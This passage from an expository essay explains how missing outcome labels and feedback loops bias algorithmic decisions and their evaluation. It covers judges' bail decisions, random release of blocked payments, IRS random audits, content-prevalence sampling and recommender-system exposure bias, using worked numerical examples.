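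Impossible results like this one are a useful warning, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose a test for them, though in practice it is likely to detect only gross violations. They also describe a weaker condition, *average monotonicity*, which allows some disagreement about the ranking. It requires only that, for each defendant, the judges who would grant release are more lenient on average than the judges who would not. But Mungan (2026) argues in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* that even this condition fails when judges have no strong presumption towards either decision and the evidence they see is equally informative about both kinds of defendant. My careful and careless judges are an example of this.

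Evidence on how much this matters comes from courts where several judges vote on the same case, which lets researchers see them disagree. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2026 study of such panels by Sigstad, which found that violations were common but too mild to cause substantial bias. According to Mungan, about 4 to 11 per cent of cases in that study may violate average monotonicity. Mungan adds that the panels heard criminal cases, where a shared presumption of innocence may have made the problem smaller than elsewhere. Among radiologists, for example, differences in skill account for about 40 per cent of the variation in how readily they make a diagnosis, according to work cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues.

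The methods for evaluating algorithms depend less on monotonicity than that literature does, but differences in skill between judges can still make their results misleading. Contraction would start with the careful judge's 66 releases. If an algorithm then jailed eight of those people at random, it would have at most 3 failures, compared with the careless judge's 9. That result would be correct for the careful judge and the algorithm together, but the improvement would come entirely from the judge's decisions.

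Kleinberg and colleagues looked for this problem in New York. If the most lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting risks that the data don't record, the people they released would have missed court less often than people with similar records released by stricter judges. But when the researchers trained a model on the lenient judges' releases, its predictions were about right for the stricter judges' releases too.

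Extrapolation doesn't require monotonicity either, but it needs the average misconduct rate to follow a smooth line as judges become more lenient. If the most lenient judges were also the most skilled, the line would slope the wrong way. Angelova and colleagues found that highly skilled judges in the city they studied were spread evenly across the range of release rates.

### Defendants nobody releases

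Even the most lenient fifth of New York judges jailed 17.1 per cent of defendants. Another judge in the group might have released some of them, but if every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, comparing judges cannot show what those defendants would have done if released. Unless some of them are released at random, researchers can only assume their outcomes or look for conclusions that hold whatever the outcomes are.

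De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using agreement among experts to fill in missing outcomes. If loan officers consistently refuse a kind of applicant, the model learns from those applicants as though they had defaulted. This is reasonable if the officers agree because they know something about the applicants, but if they share a prejudice, the model learns it. The researchers therefore recommend training on the substitute labels only when people believe the agreement comes from expertise. When that is unclear, they suggest using the labels only to evaluate models.

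Researchers can sometimes show that one rule is better than another without filling in any missing outcomes. Suppose a lender's algorithm would refuse a certain kind of applicant, but loan officers overruled it and lent to 90 per cent of them. If 80 per cent of those borrowers repaid, then at least 72 per cent of all such applicants would repay, even if everyone without a loan would have defaulted. Accepting them would therefore produce fewer errors than refusing them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies this kind of reasoning to two groups at once. It measures unfairness as the gap between the rates at which the groups receive a given decision. If the data show that the current algorithm doesn't offer the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness, the method constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and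 no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Otherwise, it remains unknown whether the current algorithm offers the best trade-off.

### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

All these methods assume that a judge affects a defendant's outcome only by deciding whether to release them. But judges also set conditions of release. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the more accurate judges were much more likely to require counselling or substance abuse treatment. If those conditions help, a defendant might return to court if released by one judge but not if released by another. Some of the more accurate judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release could then be the effect of the conditions they set.

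The label can also be wrong in the same way for every judge. For example, re-arrest records omit offences that the police miss, whichever judge released the defendant. Chen and colleagues assume that any recorded label is correct, which is hard to defend for re-arrest. Arnold and colleagues got similar results in New York whether they counted only failures to appear or only re-arrests, so their findings don't depend on arrest data. This supports their method but doesn't show that re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

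Suppose that 20 per cent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, and the police catch half of them in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so the re-arrest rates are 10 and 5 per cent. Every judge's releases show this two-to-one difference, so extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone preserves it. More data about defendants may not help either. Adding the neighbourhood to a risk model would improve its predictions of re-arrest but worsen its predictions of who commits another offence. This is a counterexample to a view that *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes as widely shared, that developers should give a risk model all the data they have because information that doesn't help will do no harm.

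## Random audits and deliberately unblocked cases

Comparing judges reveals nothing about defendants whom every judge would jail. A company or agency that controls its own decisions can fill such gaps by releasing a random selection of the cases it would have blocked, or investigating a random selection of those it would have ignored. It then knows each case's propensity because it set the propensity itself, and no unrecorded factor can have influenced the choice.

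### Releasing blocked payments

Stripe handles online payments for other businesses and scores each payment for fraud. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a fraud model that did much worse when Stripe retrained it the same way a year later. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the second had far fewer frauds to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat doesn't think this explains such a large drop.

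Stripe addressed this by letting a small random share of these payments through, a method it adapted from research on ranking advertisements. Manapat explains it with made-up numbers. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below the cut-off of 50 and go through, and 10,000 of them turn out to be fraudulent. Stripe releases 5 per cent of the 100,000 that score above 50, and 4,000 of those 5,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent.

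Each released payment represents 20 that scored above the cut-off, so the 4,000 frauds among the released payments stand for 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds the model missed brings the total to about 90,000, which gives a recall of 89 per cent. Without the released payments, Stripe would know about the 10,000 missed frauds, but not whether the model had caught 80,000 or 8,000. The next model is trained using the same weights, so each released payment counts 20 times and all other payments count once.

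Releasing a flat 5 per cent of blocked payments wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, while one that scores 51 could easily be genuine. Stripe therefore lowered the chance of release as the score rises, from a fairly high share just above the cut-off to perhaps one in 10,000 at the top. Each released payment counts 1/p times, where p is its chance of release. The company can use the same records to test any number of new models or cut-offs, whereas an A/B test covers only the versions included in it.

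To see what this does to cost and variance, suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments are close to the cut-off and include 8,000 frauds. The other 80,000 have very high scores and include 72,000 frauds. The standard errors below measure how far the weighted estimates typically fall from the truth by chance.

| | Release 5% of all | Release 20% near the cut-off and 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
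| Payments released | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| Frauds released | 4,000 | 2,320 |
| Standard error, frauds near the cut-off | 390 | 180 |
| Standard error, all frauds above the cut-off | 1,230 | 2,680 |

The second policy lets through 42 per cent fewer frauds and gives a better estimate at the scores where Stripe might move the cut-off. But its estimate of total fraud is worse, because each payment released from the highest scores represents 100. When Stripe first tracked its model's performance over a moving 90-day window, the figures fluctuated because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could shift them as it entered or left the window.

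The method also assumes that the released cases are independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking the whole checkout session.

### Investigating only the highest scores

Insurers usually investigate the claims that their model considers most likely to be fraudulent. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show in a simulation that this can leave the model wrong however many claims the insurer investigates. Each claim has two features, x₁ and x₂, with values between 0 and 1, and the probability of fraud is

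1/(1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂))

The true weights θ₁ and θ₂ are both 1. The insurer starts with estimates of 2 and 1, is equally unsure about both, and updates them after each investigation.

A claim with both features equal to 1 always gets the highest score. The fraud rate among such claims depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, so the insurer learns that the weights add up to 2 but not what each one is. Its first guess at the total was 1 too high, so it lowers each weight by about 0.5, to about 1.5 and 0.5. It will then estimate an 82 per cent chance of fraud for a claim with only the first feature and 62 per cent for a claim with only the second, although the true chance is 73 per cent for both. Investigating more claims with both features can't correct this.

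Revelas and colleagues propose instead to pick claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. In 50 simulated runs of 1,000 investigations each, this strategy recovered the true weights. They conjecture that a strategy will recover the true weights if the average of the matrix xx′ over the investigated claims converges to an invertible matrix. This requires the investigated claims to vary enough to separate the effect of each feature. If every investigated claim has both features equal to 1, the matrix consists of four ones and has no inverse.

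The insurer's mistake does little harm in the simulation, because claims with both features equal to 1 really are the riskiest and one is always available. A real insurer also has to rank claims on days without such obvious candidates.

Revelas and colleagues also prove that an insurer whose model has the right mathematical form can update it without weighting the investigated claims, as long as the insurer selects claims using only information it has recorded. The top-score strategy fails because the claims it selects are too alike, and reweighting them would not help. Weights like Stripe's are useful when the model is only an approximation and has to fit the whole population as closely as possible.

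Some random strategies still neglect low-risk cases. In *Thompson sampling*, the insurer draws a plausible fraud rate for each kind of claim from its current beliefs and investigates the kind with the highest draw. In another simulation, this method learned high fraud rates quickly but had difficulty learning low ones, because it rarely investigated the kinds of claim where fraud was rare.

### How much randomness is enough

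Suppose a lender gains 20 on each repaid loan and loses 80 on each default, so it breaks even if 80 per cent of borrowers repay. It thinks a new kind of applicant is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 90 or 60 per cent. The average is 75 per cent, so it expects to lose 5 on each loan. Lending to 100 of these applicants would lose 500 on average but would almost certainly reveal the true rate. If the rate is 90 per cent, each later loan earns 10 on average. There is an even chance of this, so the lender can expect the trial to pay for itself if at least 100 more applicants follow.

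Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, derives the best policy for such a lender when all applicants look alike. If the lender values future profits less than present ones, it should accept everyone until the repayment record becomes bad enough, and then stop for good. It should tolerate a worse record at first and become stricter as evidence builds up. Under this policy, a run of bad luck can make the lender give up on a group that would have been profitable without ever finding out. If the lender cares about its average profit over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of acceptance, because the cost of learning becomes negligible in the average. Both calculations leave out the harm to applicants whom the lender wrongly refuses.

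Estimating a rate requires a certain number of random cases, which barely depends on the size of the population. For a rate q and a margin of error m at 95 per cent confidence, the number is about

q(1 − q)(1.96/m)²

For a rate of 25 per cent and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 800 cases. For a rate of 0.1 per cent and a margin of a tenth of that rate, it gives about 384,000.

### Random tax audits

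The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has run random audits alongside its targeted ones for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS selects about 15,000 returns a year at random, within groups based on income and tax credits, and checks them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train a model that selects returns for some of the targeted audits. The IRS does not train that model on the results of targeted audits, so unlike Rotterdam's welfare model, it doesn't learn from its own choices.

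Random audits also produce better labels than postal audits, which make up about 70 per cent of US audits and usually cover only a few items on the return. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the item, so a recorded error may mean only that the taxpayer missed a letter.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, combined 780,627 targeted audits of returns for 2014 with 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't use race to select returns. The IRS doesn't record race either, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. The lower figure comes from a calculation that should understate the gap, and the higher figure from one that should overstate it. They checked this against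 voter records in North Carolina.

The audit rates alone don't show whether Black taxpayers had underreported more tax. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to test this among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, where the racial gap in audit rates was largest. Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in a group of 10,000 and finds that 30 of them underreported by more than $5,000. If random audits show that 10 per cent of the whole group, or 1,000 people, underreported by that much, then the IRS audited 30 of those 1,000, or 3 per cent. The researchers calculated this rate by race for different amounts of underreporting, and Black claimants had a higher audit rate at every level.

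The researchers then used the random audits to simulate other ways of selecting returns. When the simulated system selected returns to find overclaimed credits, the stated aim of the main IRS programme for these claimants, it audited Black claimants more often. When it selected returns to find the largest total of unreported tax, it audited them less often. The largest sums came from people who hid business income, most of whom were not Black. Returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on which children a person can claim. Targeted audits couldn't have supported this comparison, because an audit about a child's eligibility usually reveals little about business income.

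### Combining revenue with measurement

Random audits recover less money than targeted ones. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure underreporting. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used each method to select 600 returns a year, with a one-year delay before the results became available.

Their own method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, first predicts the unreported tax on each return and groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It then draws a bin, favouring riskier ones, and picks a return at random from it. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours risky bins, and another can guarantee every bin a minimum chance of being drawn. Because each return's chance of selection, p, is known, weighting the results by 1/p gives an unbiased estimate of average underreporting.

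| Method | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, plus 10% at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first two methods estimate underreporting from their model's predictions for every return. Making a tenth of the audits random cost about 5 per cent of the revenue and cut the average error by more than half. Estimating underreporting from the random tenth alone would remove the bias in theory, but that leaves only about 60 audits a year, and the spread of the estimates was 37.4 per cent.

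Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as purely random audits, and its estimates had almost no bias. However, they varied so much that they were usually further from the truth than those of the method with 10 per cent random audits. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 25 per cent for Adaptive Bin Sampling and 10 per cent for the other method. Henderson and colleagues still consider the other method too biased for many government uses. They could measure its bias because they knew the true answer in their test, but an agency would not know it.

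### Sampling what users see

Facebook (2019) estimates how much violating content its moderation misses by having a sample of viewed content labelled, including content that nobody reported. This gives *prevalence*, the share of views that went to violating content. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one, so prevalence measures how often users see violations rather than how many violating posts exist.

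Meta estimated that violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21 per cent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, or about one view in 500. That was up from 0.15 to 0.16 per cent at the end of 2025, and Meta attributed the increase to real-world events. Over the same period, adult nudity and sexual activity fell from between 0.10 and 0.11 per cent to between 0.07 and 0.08 per cent. Meta credited language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. But it had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence, so the new measurement method may have contributed to the change.

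YouTube makes a similar estimate from a sample of views, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Rule changes can also affect this estimate. Stricter rules on gambling content, which YouTube adopted in early 2025, raised it slightly (Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*).

Pinterest measures every day how common policy-violating content is on its platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The sample favours content with many views and a high risk score, but every item has some chance of selection, even without a risk score. The estimate then weights the sampled items to correct for their unequal chances of selection. An AI model labels the items for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The estimates correlate only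 weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports would be a poor substitute.

Favouring risky content helps most when nearly all the violations have high risk scores. Suppose 1,000 of a million views are of violating content, and 800 of those are among the 10,000 views with the highest risk scores. A simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain about ten violations and give an estimate with a standard error of 32 per cent. If the platform takes half the sample from the high-risk views, it finds about 400 violations, but the standard error falls only to 20 per cent. Most of the remaining error comes from the 990,000 lower-risk views, because the sample will contain only about one violation from that group, and each violation found there counts as 198 in the estimate.

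### When the auditor makes mistakes

For rare violations, even a very accurate labeller can produce a badly wrong estimate. Dobi and colleagues write the measured prevalence as

rθ + f(1 − θ)

where θ is the true prevalence, r is the share of violations that the labeller recognises and f is the share of acceptable content that it wrongly labels as violating. If θ and f are both 0.1 per cent and r is 90 per cent, the measured prevalence is 0.19 per cent, almost double the truth. A larger sample would give the same wrong answer more precisely. Missed violations matter much less, since they can only reduce the figure by a tenth here.

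If the platform knows r and f, it can recover the true prevalence by subtracting f from the measured figure and dividing the result by r − f. But f is hard to estimate. If experts check 10,000 acceptable items and find ten that the labeller got wrong, a 95 per cent range for f is about 0.04 to 0.16 per cent. The corrected prevalence could then be from about 0.03 to 0.17 per cent. Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure and makes the correction only when monitoring suggests that the errors have become too large to ignore. Its staff also treat sudden increases as suspect until they have relabelled the sample and experts have checked the most influential items.

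Tax auditors make the opposite kind of mistake. Henderson and colleagues note that random audits may not accurately measure misreporting by people with very high incomes. If auditors can't find the hidden income, auditing more of these people at random won't reveal it.

Audits can also change the behaviour they measure. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, find that people generally report their taxes much more accurately after a face-to-face audit, while audits by post sometimes make them less compliant. A random audit can therefore assess this year's return fairly but change how the person reports next year.

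### Who bears the cost

Releasing cases at random does harm when the system was right to block them. The lender Monedo approved 1,967 loans at random, and these included about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, the business that made the sale normally has to return the money. A payment company that releases suspected frauds to improve its model therefore has to decide whether to compensate the business.

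Random audits place a burden on innocent people. In Henderson and colleagues' test, 53.1 per cent of the random audits found less than $200 of unreported tax. If an audit starts before the IRS has paid a taxpayer's refund, the agency usually freezes the refund during the audit, which can be hard on a low-income family.

In bail cases, a court would have to randomly release some defendants it considers dangerous, putting possible victims at risk. In medicine, getting the missing label may require a biopsy or cardiac catheterisation, and doctors can't justify an invasive procedure on a healthy-looking patient just to complete a dataset.

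A court or hospital might still accept random choices in borderline cases, where professionals have no strong view either way. It could use the results to judge whether to move its cut-off a little, much as natural variation between judges already allows. But the outcomes of cases far from the cut-off would remain unknown.

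## Recommender systems trained on clicks

Shops, streaming services and search engines use *recommender systems*, models that choose items to show each user and then learn from what users click, buy or rate. These businesses can experiment with their decisions more freely than a court or a tax authority can, because showing someone a film they don't want does far less harm than releasing a fraudulent payment or a dangerous defendant.

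A user clicks an item only if the site shows it, the user notices it, and the user prefers it to the items beside it. Many systems count every item without a click as unwanted, although the user may never have seen it. This makes a click a detection label, like an arrest. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes *exposure bias*, which arises because users can react only to what the site shows them, and *position bias*, which arises because they notice and trust the top of a list more than the rest.

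In an invented example, users like films A and B equally. Twenty per cent of users who notice either film click on it, unless something better appears next to it. Over 1,000 visits, the site shows A nine times as often as B.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks if everyone notices both films | 180 | 20 |
| Clicks if only half of users notice B, low on the page | 180 | 10 |
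| Clicks if a stronger film beside B also takes half its clicks | 180 | 5 |

If everyone notices both films, dividing clicks by showings gives the correct 20 per cent for each. If B is low on the page, its propensity, the chance that a user sees it, is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 for A, and inverse propensity weighting gives an estimate of 200 clicks for each film. If the stronger film appears beside B, the same weights give 200 clicks for A but only 100 for B, because they correct for the chance that a user saw B but not for competition from the stronger film.

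Suppose the site now shows the films in proportion to their latest clicks and keeps B low on the page. The ratio of showings doubles every round, from 9:1 to 18:1 to 36:1 and so on.

### Why the better-exposed items win

Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation*, prove a general version of this result for systems that suggest links, such as papers to cite or people to follow. Each paper in their model belongs to a category. The system recommends a category in proportion to the links it received in the previous round, and a recommended paper gets a link with probability q. This is the probability that the author comes across the paper, multiplied by the probability of citing it after that. If category 1 has a higher q than category 2, its share of the recommendations for the two approaches

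1 − 1/(1 + c^t)

after t rounds, where c is q₁/q₂. The formula is exact only in the limit of very many papers. For a finite number, Gupta and colleagues prove that the shares very probably move in this direction at every round.

In the paper's example, a machine-learning researcher comes across 90 per cent of papers in machine learning and 60 per cent of those in physics, and would cite 80 per cent of the papers in either field. The value of q is 0.72 for machine learning and 0.48 for physics, so c is 1.5. Physics gets 40 per cent of recommendations after one round, 12 per cent after five and less than 2 per cent after ten, although its papers are just as relevant. The same arithmetic applies to the police department that retrains only on its latest discoveries.

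If the system estimates the researcher's exposure correctly and divides by it, c becomes 1 and the two fields keep equal shares. But the correction in the proof doesn't divide by how often the system recommended each field. If the researcher would cite 80 per cent of machine-learning papers and 72 per cent of physics papers, c is 80/72, or about 1.11, and physics still disappears, but more slowly. Dividing by the recommendation shares as well would hold the split at 80 to 72, much as Ensign and colleagues' filter keeps patrols in proportion to crime.

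Gupta and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop using 410 real papers with invented exposure and citation probabilities. The system recommended a growing share of papers from the author's own field unless a correction was applied, which kept the share stable. In a separate test on 41,600 papers, they again simulated exposure, so they knew every citation that full exposure would have produced. Their corrections raised the share of predicted citations that were right from 67 per cent to 82 or 83 per cent.

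### A narrowing system and a changing user

The researcher in that model wants the same papers throughout. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, also consider users whose interests change because of what they see. They use *filter bubble* to mean that a system shows a limited selection, and *echo chamber* to mean that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest. Either can occur without the other, since a site may narrow its selection while the user's tastes stay the same, and tastes may drift even if the site picks items at random.

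In the simplest version, the site keeps showing a user one item. The user's interest in it is μ, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike, and it changes at each showing:

μ_(t+1) = (1 + k)μ_t + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is positive, the gap between the user's interest and −b/k grows by a factor of 1 + k with each showing. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, a mild interest of 1 becomes 10.8 after 25 showings, and a mild dislike of −1 becomes −10.8. If k is below −2, interest swings back and forth by ever larger amounts.

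Jiang and colleagues also prove a result for interests that change partly at random. If the site never stops showing the item, interest is certain to diverge, upwards or downwards, under these conditions:

- Above some level of interest there is always a chance of a further rise, and below it a chance of a further fall.
- No single step exceeds some maximum size.
- When interest is very high, the average step is upwards by at least some fixed amount, and when it is very low, downwards by at least that amount.

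The theorem also has a technical condition on the continuity of the random steps. Without the requirements on step size and average direction, it guarantees only that interest will eventually pass any given limit, and interest may then come back. An interest that moves up or down on a coin toss does this too, so the weaker result can hold even if exposure reinforces nothing.

The recommender system can change how fast interests diverge, because it decides how often to show each item. In a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time, Jiang and colleagues gave each item its own step size, which set how much each showing changed the user's interest. For about half of the items, a click raised interest and a skipped showing lowered it. Four of the five systems tested soon concentrated on the five items for which clicks raised interest most. The fifth chose items at random, and interests still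 drifted, but slowly. Among the other four, systems that predicted better because they knew the user's interests or the step sizes exactly caused faster drift than systems that had to learn from clicks.

The effect of random exploration, the usual remedy for missing labels, depended on the amount of noise. Adding a little noise to a system with accurate information about the user's interests sped up the drift, because the system happened to recommend items that reinforced themselves faster than the ones it already ranked highest. More noise slowed the drift.

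A site can also limit how often it shows each item, but only if the catalogue grows at least in proportion to the number of showings. Otherwise the number of times some item appears must grow without limit. In the simulation, a catalogue that grew this fast stopped the drift for the random system and for two that explored, but not for the two that were given the user's interests or the step sizes in advance and kept showing their top-ranked items.

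Jiang and colleagues simulated a single user and acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly in practice. The field evidence they cite is divided. One study of Facebook found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did, and several studies of online news found evidence against the effect.

### Do recommendations make users more alike?

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the effect of the feedback loop on a community of 100 users whose tastes never change. Each user gets a fixed value, or *utility*, from each item and knows nearly all of that value before choosing. Users also favour items near the top of the list, so an item in tenth place has to be about six times as attractive as the top one for a user to choose it.

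The study measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. It paired each user with the most similar other user and compared the result with that under an ideal system, which ranked items by their true value. When the systems trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level. When the systems retrained after every round, all except the random one made users more alike than the ideal system did, and the gap kept growing with no matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility than the ideal system would have given them tended to be the most homogenised.

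Chaney and colleagues' finding depends heavily on how users are paired for comparison. They had paired users whom the algorithm considered similar, and those pairs changed each time it retrained. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) spent months replicating the study for *Simulation as Experiment*. They at first paired users by their true tastes instead, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. With that pairing, two of the main algorithms made users less alike than the ideal system did. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, because they averaged results across 400 runs, compared with ten in the original study.

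Both ways of pairing are reasonable, so the simulation doesn't support a general claim that retraining makes people too similar. Its results are also hard to compare with those of Jiang and colleagues, who measured how far a user moves from their own starting point. According to Winecoff and colleagues, another simulation suggests that recommendations can prevent each person's consumption from narrowing while making people more alike.

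### Weighting ratings

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied inverse propensity weighting to ratings. Ordinary *matrix factorisation* gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, then predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce the error on known ratings. The weighted version multiplies each error by the inverse of the propensity, which is the chance that this user would rate this item.

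Weighting also matters for testing. In a simulation based on film ratings, one set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another did the same for an equal number of four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Because people seldom rate films they dislike, a test on observed ratings alone gave errors of 0.011 and 0.173, which made the much worse set look better. The weighted test recovered both true figures.

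For a test on real ratings, researchers need people to rate items that neither they nor a system chose. Two datasets provide this:

| | Yahoo songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Training ratings | More than 300,000, for songs that 15,400 users chose to rate | 24 from each of 290 people, for coats they had looked at |
| Test ratings | 10 random songs for each of 5,400 users | 16 random coats for each person |
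| Squared error without weights | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Squared error with weights | 0.989 | 1.093 |

Weighting cut the error by 48 per cent for songs but by only 9 per cent for coats, possibly because Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities differently. For songs, they set aside 5 per cent of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how common each rating would be if people rated every song. If five-star ratings made up 20 per cent of volunteered ratings but only 5 per cent of random ones, people would be four times as likely as average to rate a song they loved. These propensities depend on the rating itself, so they can correct labels that are missing not at random. For coats, the researchers estimated propensities only from recorded features such as age, gender and type of coat. The improvement for songs therefore came partly from a small random sample that the unweighted method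 didn't use.

The experiments on both datasets cover a single round of training. They show that weighting can improve predictions of what people would think of unfamiliar items, but not whether it stops a feedback loop over many rounds.

### Measuring position by swapping results

A search engine's click records don't show whether a user looked at an unclicked result and found it irrelevant or never looked at it. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes a simple way to separate the two, by swapping two results at random. Suppose the top result gets 30 clicks per 100 searches when it stays at the top, and 12 when the engine moves it to fifth place. The result is equally relevant in both places, so users must be 40 per cent as likely to examine fifth place as first. The engine needs only these relative figures, because multiplying every examination probability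 by the same number doesn't change which ranking does best.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. To estimate the propensity of each position, the engine spent seven days swapping its top result with one from a random position among the first 21. The lowest estimate was about 12 per cent of that for first place. The researchers then trained a new ranking method on 7,192 clicks from 21 days of ordinary use, using the propensity of its position to weight each click.

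To compare the new method with the engine's existing one, the researchers mixed results from both into the same list and recorded which method's results users clicked. The new method did significantly better. The existing ranking used hand-set weights, so another method that learned from clicks might have produced part of the same gain.

Because the clicks were simulated, the true relevance of every result was known. With more clicks, the weighted learner approached the performance of a learner given that relevance, while the unweighted one barely improved. With few clicks, the unweighted learner performed better, because rare clicks with large weights made the weighted one unstable.

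Joachims and colleagues prove that accidental clicks don't change which ranking is best in the long run if users are equally likely to click by mistake on every irrelevant result they examine. A misleading headline breaks that condition because it attracts extra clicks to its article wherever the article appears.

Swapping results makes some searches worse, so later work looked for ways to avoid it. Agarwal, Zaitsev and Joachims (2018), in *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank*, use logs from several ranking methods that the same engine has already run, since different methods often put the same result in different places. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) reports a correction for eBay's search that also needs no random changes to the results. Models with two different position corrections did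 significantly better than an uncorrected model on logged data, but these tests don't show whether shoppers found what they wanted sooner.

### Accounting for the alternatives

Position weights can't deal with the stronger film that took half of B's clicks. *Discrete choice models*, which economists developed to study decisions such as which product to buy, use the whole set of options on the screen. The most common one, the *multinomial logit*, gives each item j a score V_j and sets the probability that a user picks it from the set C to

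e^(V_j) / Σ e^(V_i)

where the sum runs over the items in C. An item that wins half its contests against a popular rival gets that rival's high score. An item that wins half its contests against an unpopular rival gets a low one.

Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, tested how a course's exposure affects its ranking. In an online study, each participant made 40 choices among sets of four educational courses. The researchers then built pairs of training sets that differed only in how often five of the courses appeared or in which courses appeared beside them. Showing a course about three times as often moved it up by up to 17 places out of 50 in the rankings of conventional systems. Changing which courses appeared beside it shifted it by 8 to 10 places.

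Two existing corrections reduced the effect of overexposure by about a third, but no existing correction with useful accuracy noticeably reduced the effect of competition. The choice models removed nearly all of both effects. A simpler model that treated each displayed course as a separate yes-or-no decision handled overexposure but not competition. Krause and colleagues set the amount of overexposure themselves, so the effect on a real site could be much larger or smaller.

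These models depend on assumptions about how people choose. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) gives an example in which users choose a strong item 88.1 per cent of the time and a weak one 11.9 per cent. When a third item is added, users choose it 24.5 per cent of the time. Under the multinomial logit, the original two items lose the same proportion of their choices, so the weak item falls to 9.0 per cent. Under another standard model, it falls to 5.3 per cent. If users follow the second model but the system assumes the first, it will misjudge what they like.

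Krause and Oosterhuis therefore built a model that learns both users' preferences and the pattern of choice from the data. In tests on artificial data, it stayed accurate whichever pattern had produced the choices, while the standard models were reliable only when their assumptions were true. The new model still assumes that the random part of each choice is independent from item to item, which may be wrong for close substitutes.

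To use any choice model, a service has to record what it displayed as well as what users clicked. Krause and colleagues name two services that have released such data, the Norwegian marketplace finn.no and the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet.

### Reserving traffic for exploration

A correction can use only the items that users had a chance to see. *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Bozal and colleagues, 2020) simulates a system that at first never showed the user's favourite options. A choice model didn't mark those options down for their lack of clicks, but it identified them as the best only because the system also occasionally showed options whose appeal was uncertain.

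The most direct method is to fill a small share of recommendation slots at random, much as Stripe releases some suspicious payments. If a site makes a million recommendations a day and reserves 1 per cent of them for random items, it gets 10,000 unbiased observations a day, which is plenty for comparing two systems. But if the catalogue has 100,000 items, each is shown at random only once every ten days on average. Estimating a click rate of 2 per cent to within half a percentage point requires about 3,000 showings, which would take more than 80 years. A site therefore has to use random traffic to learn about kinds of item, or direct its exploration to the items it is least sure about.

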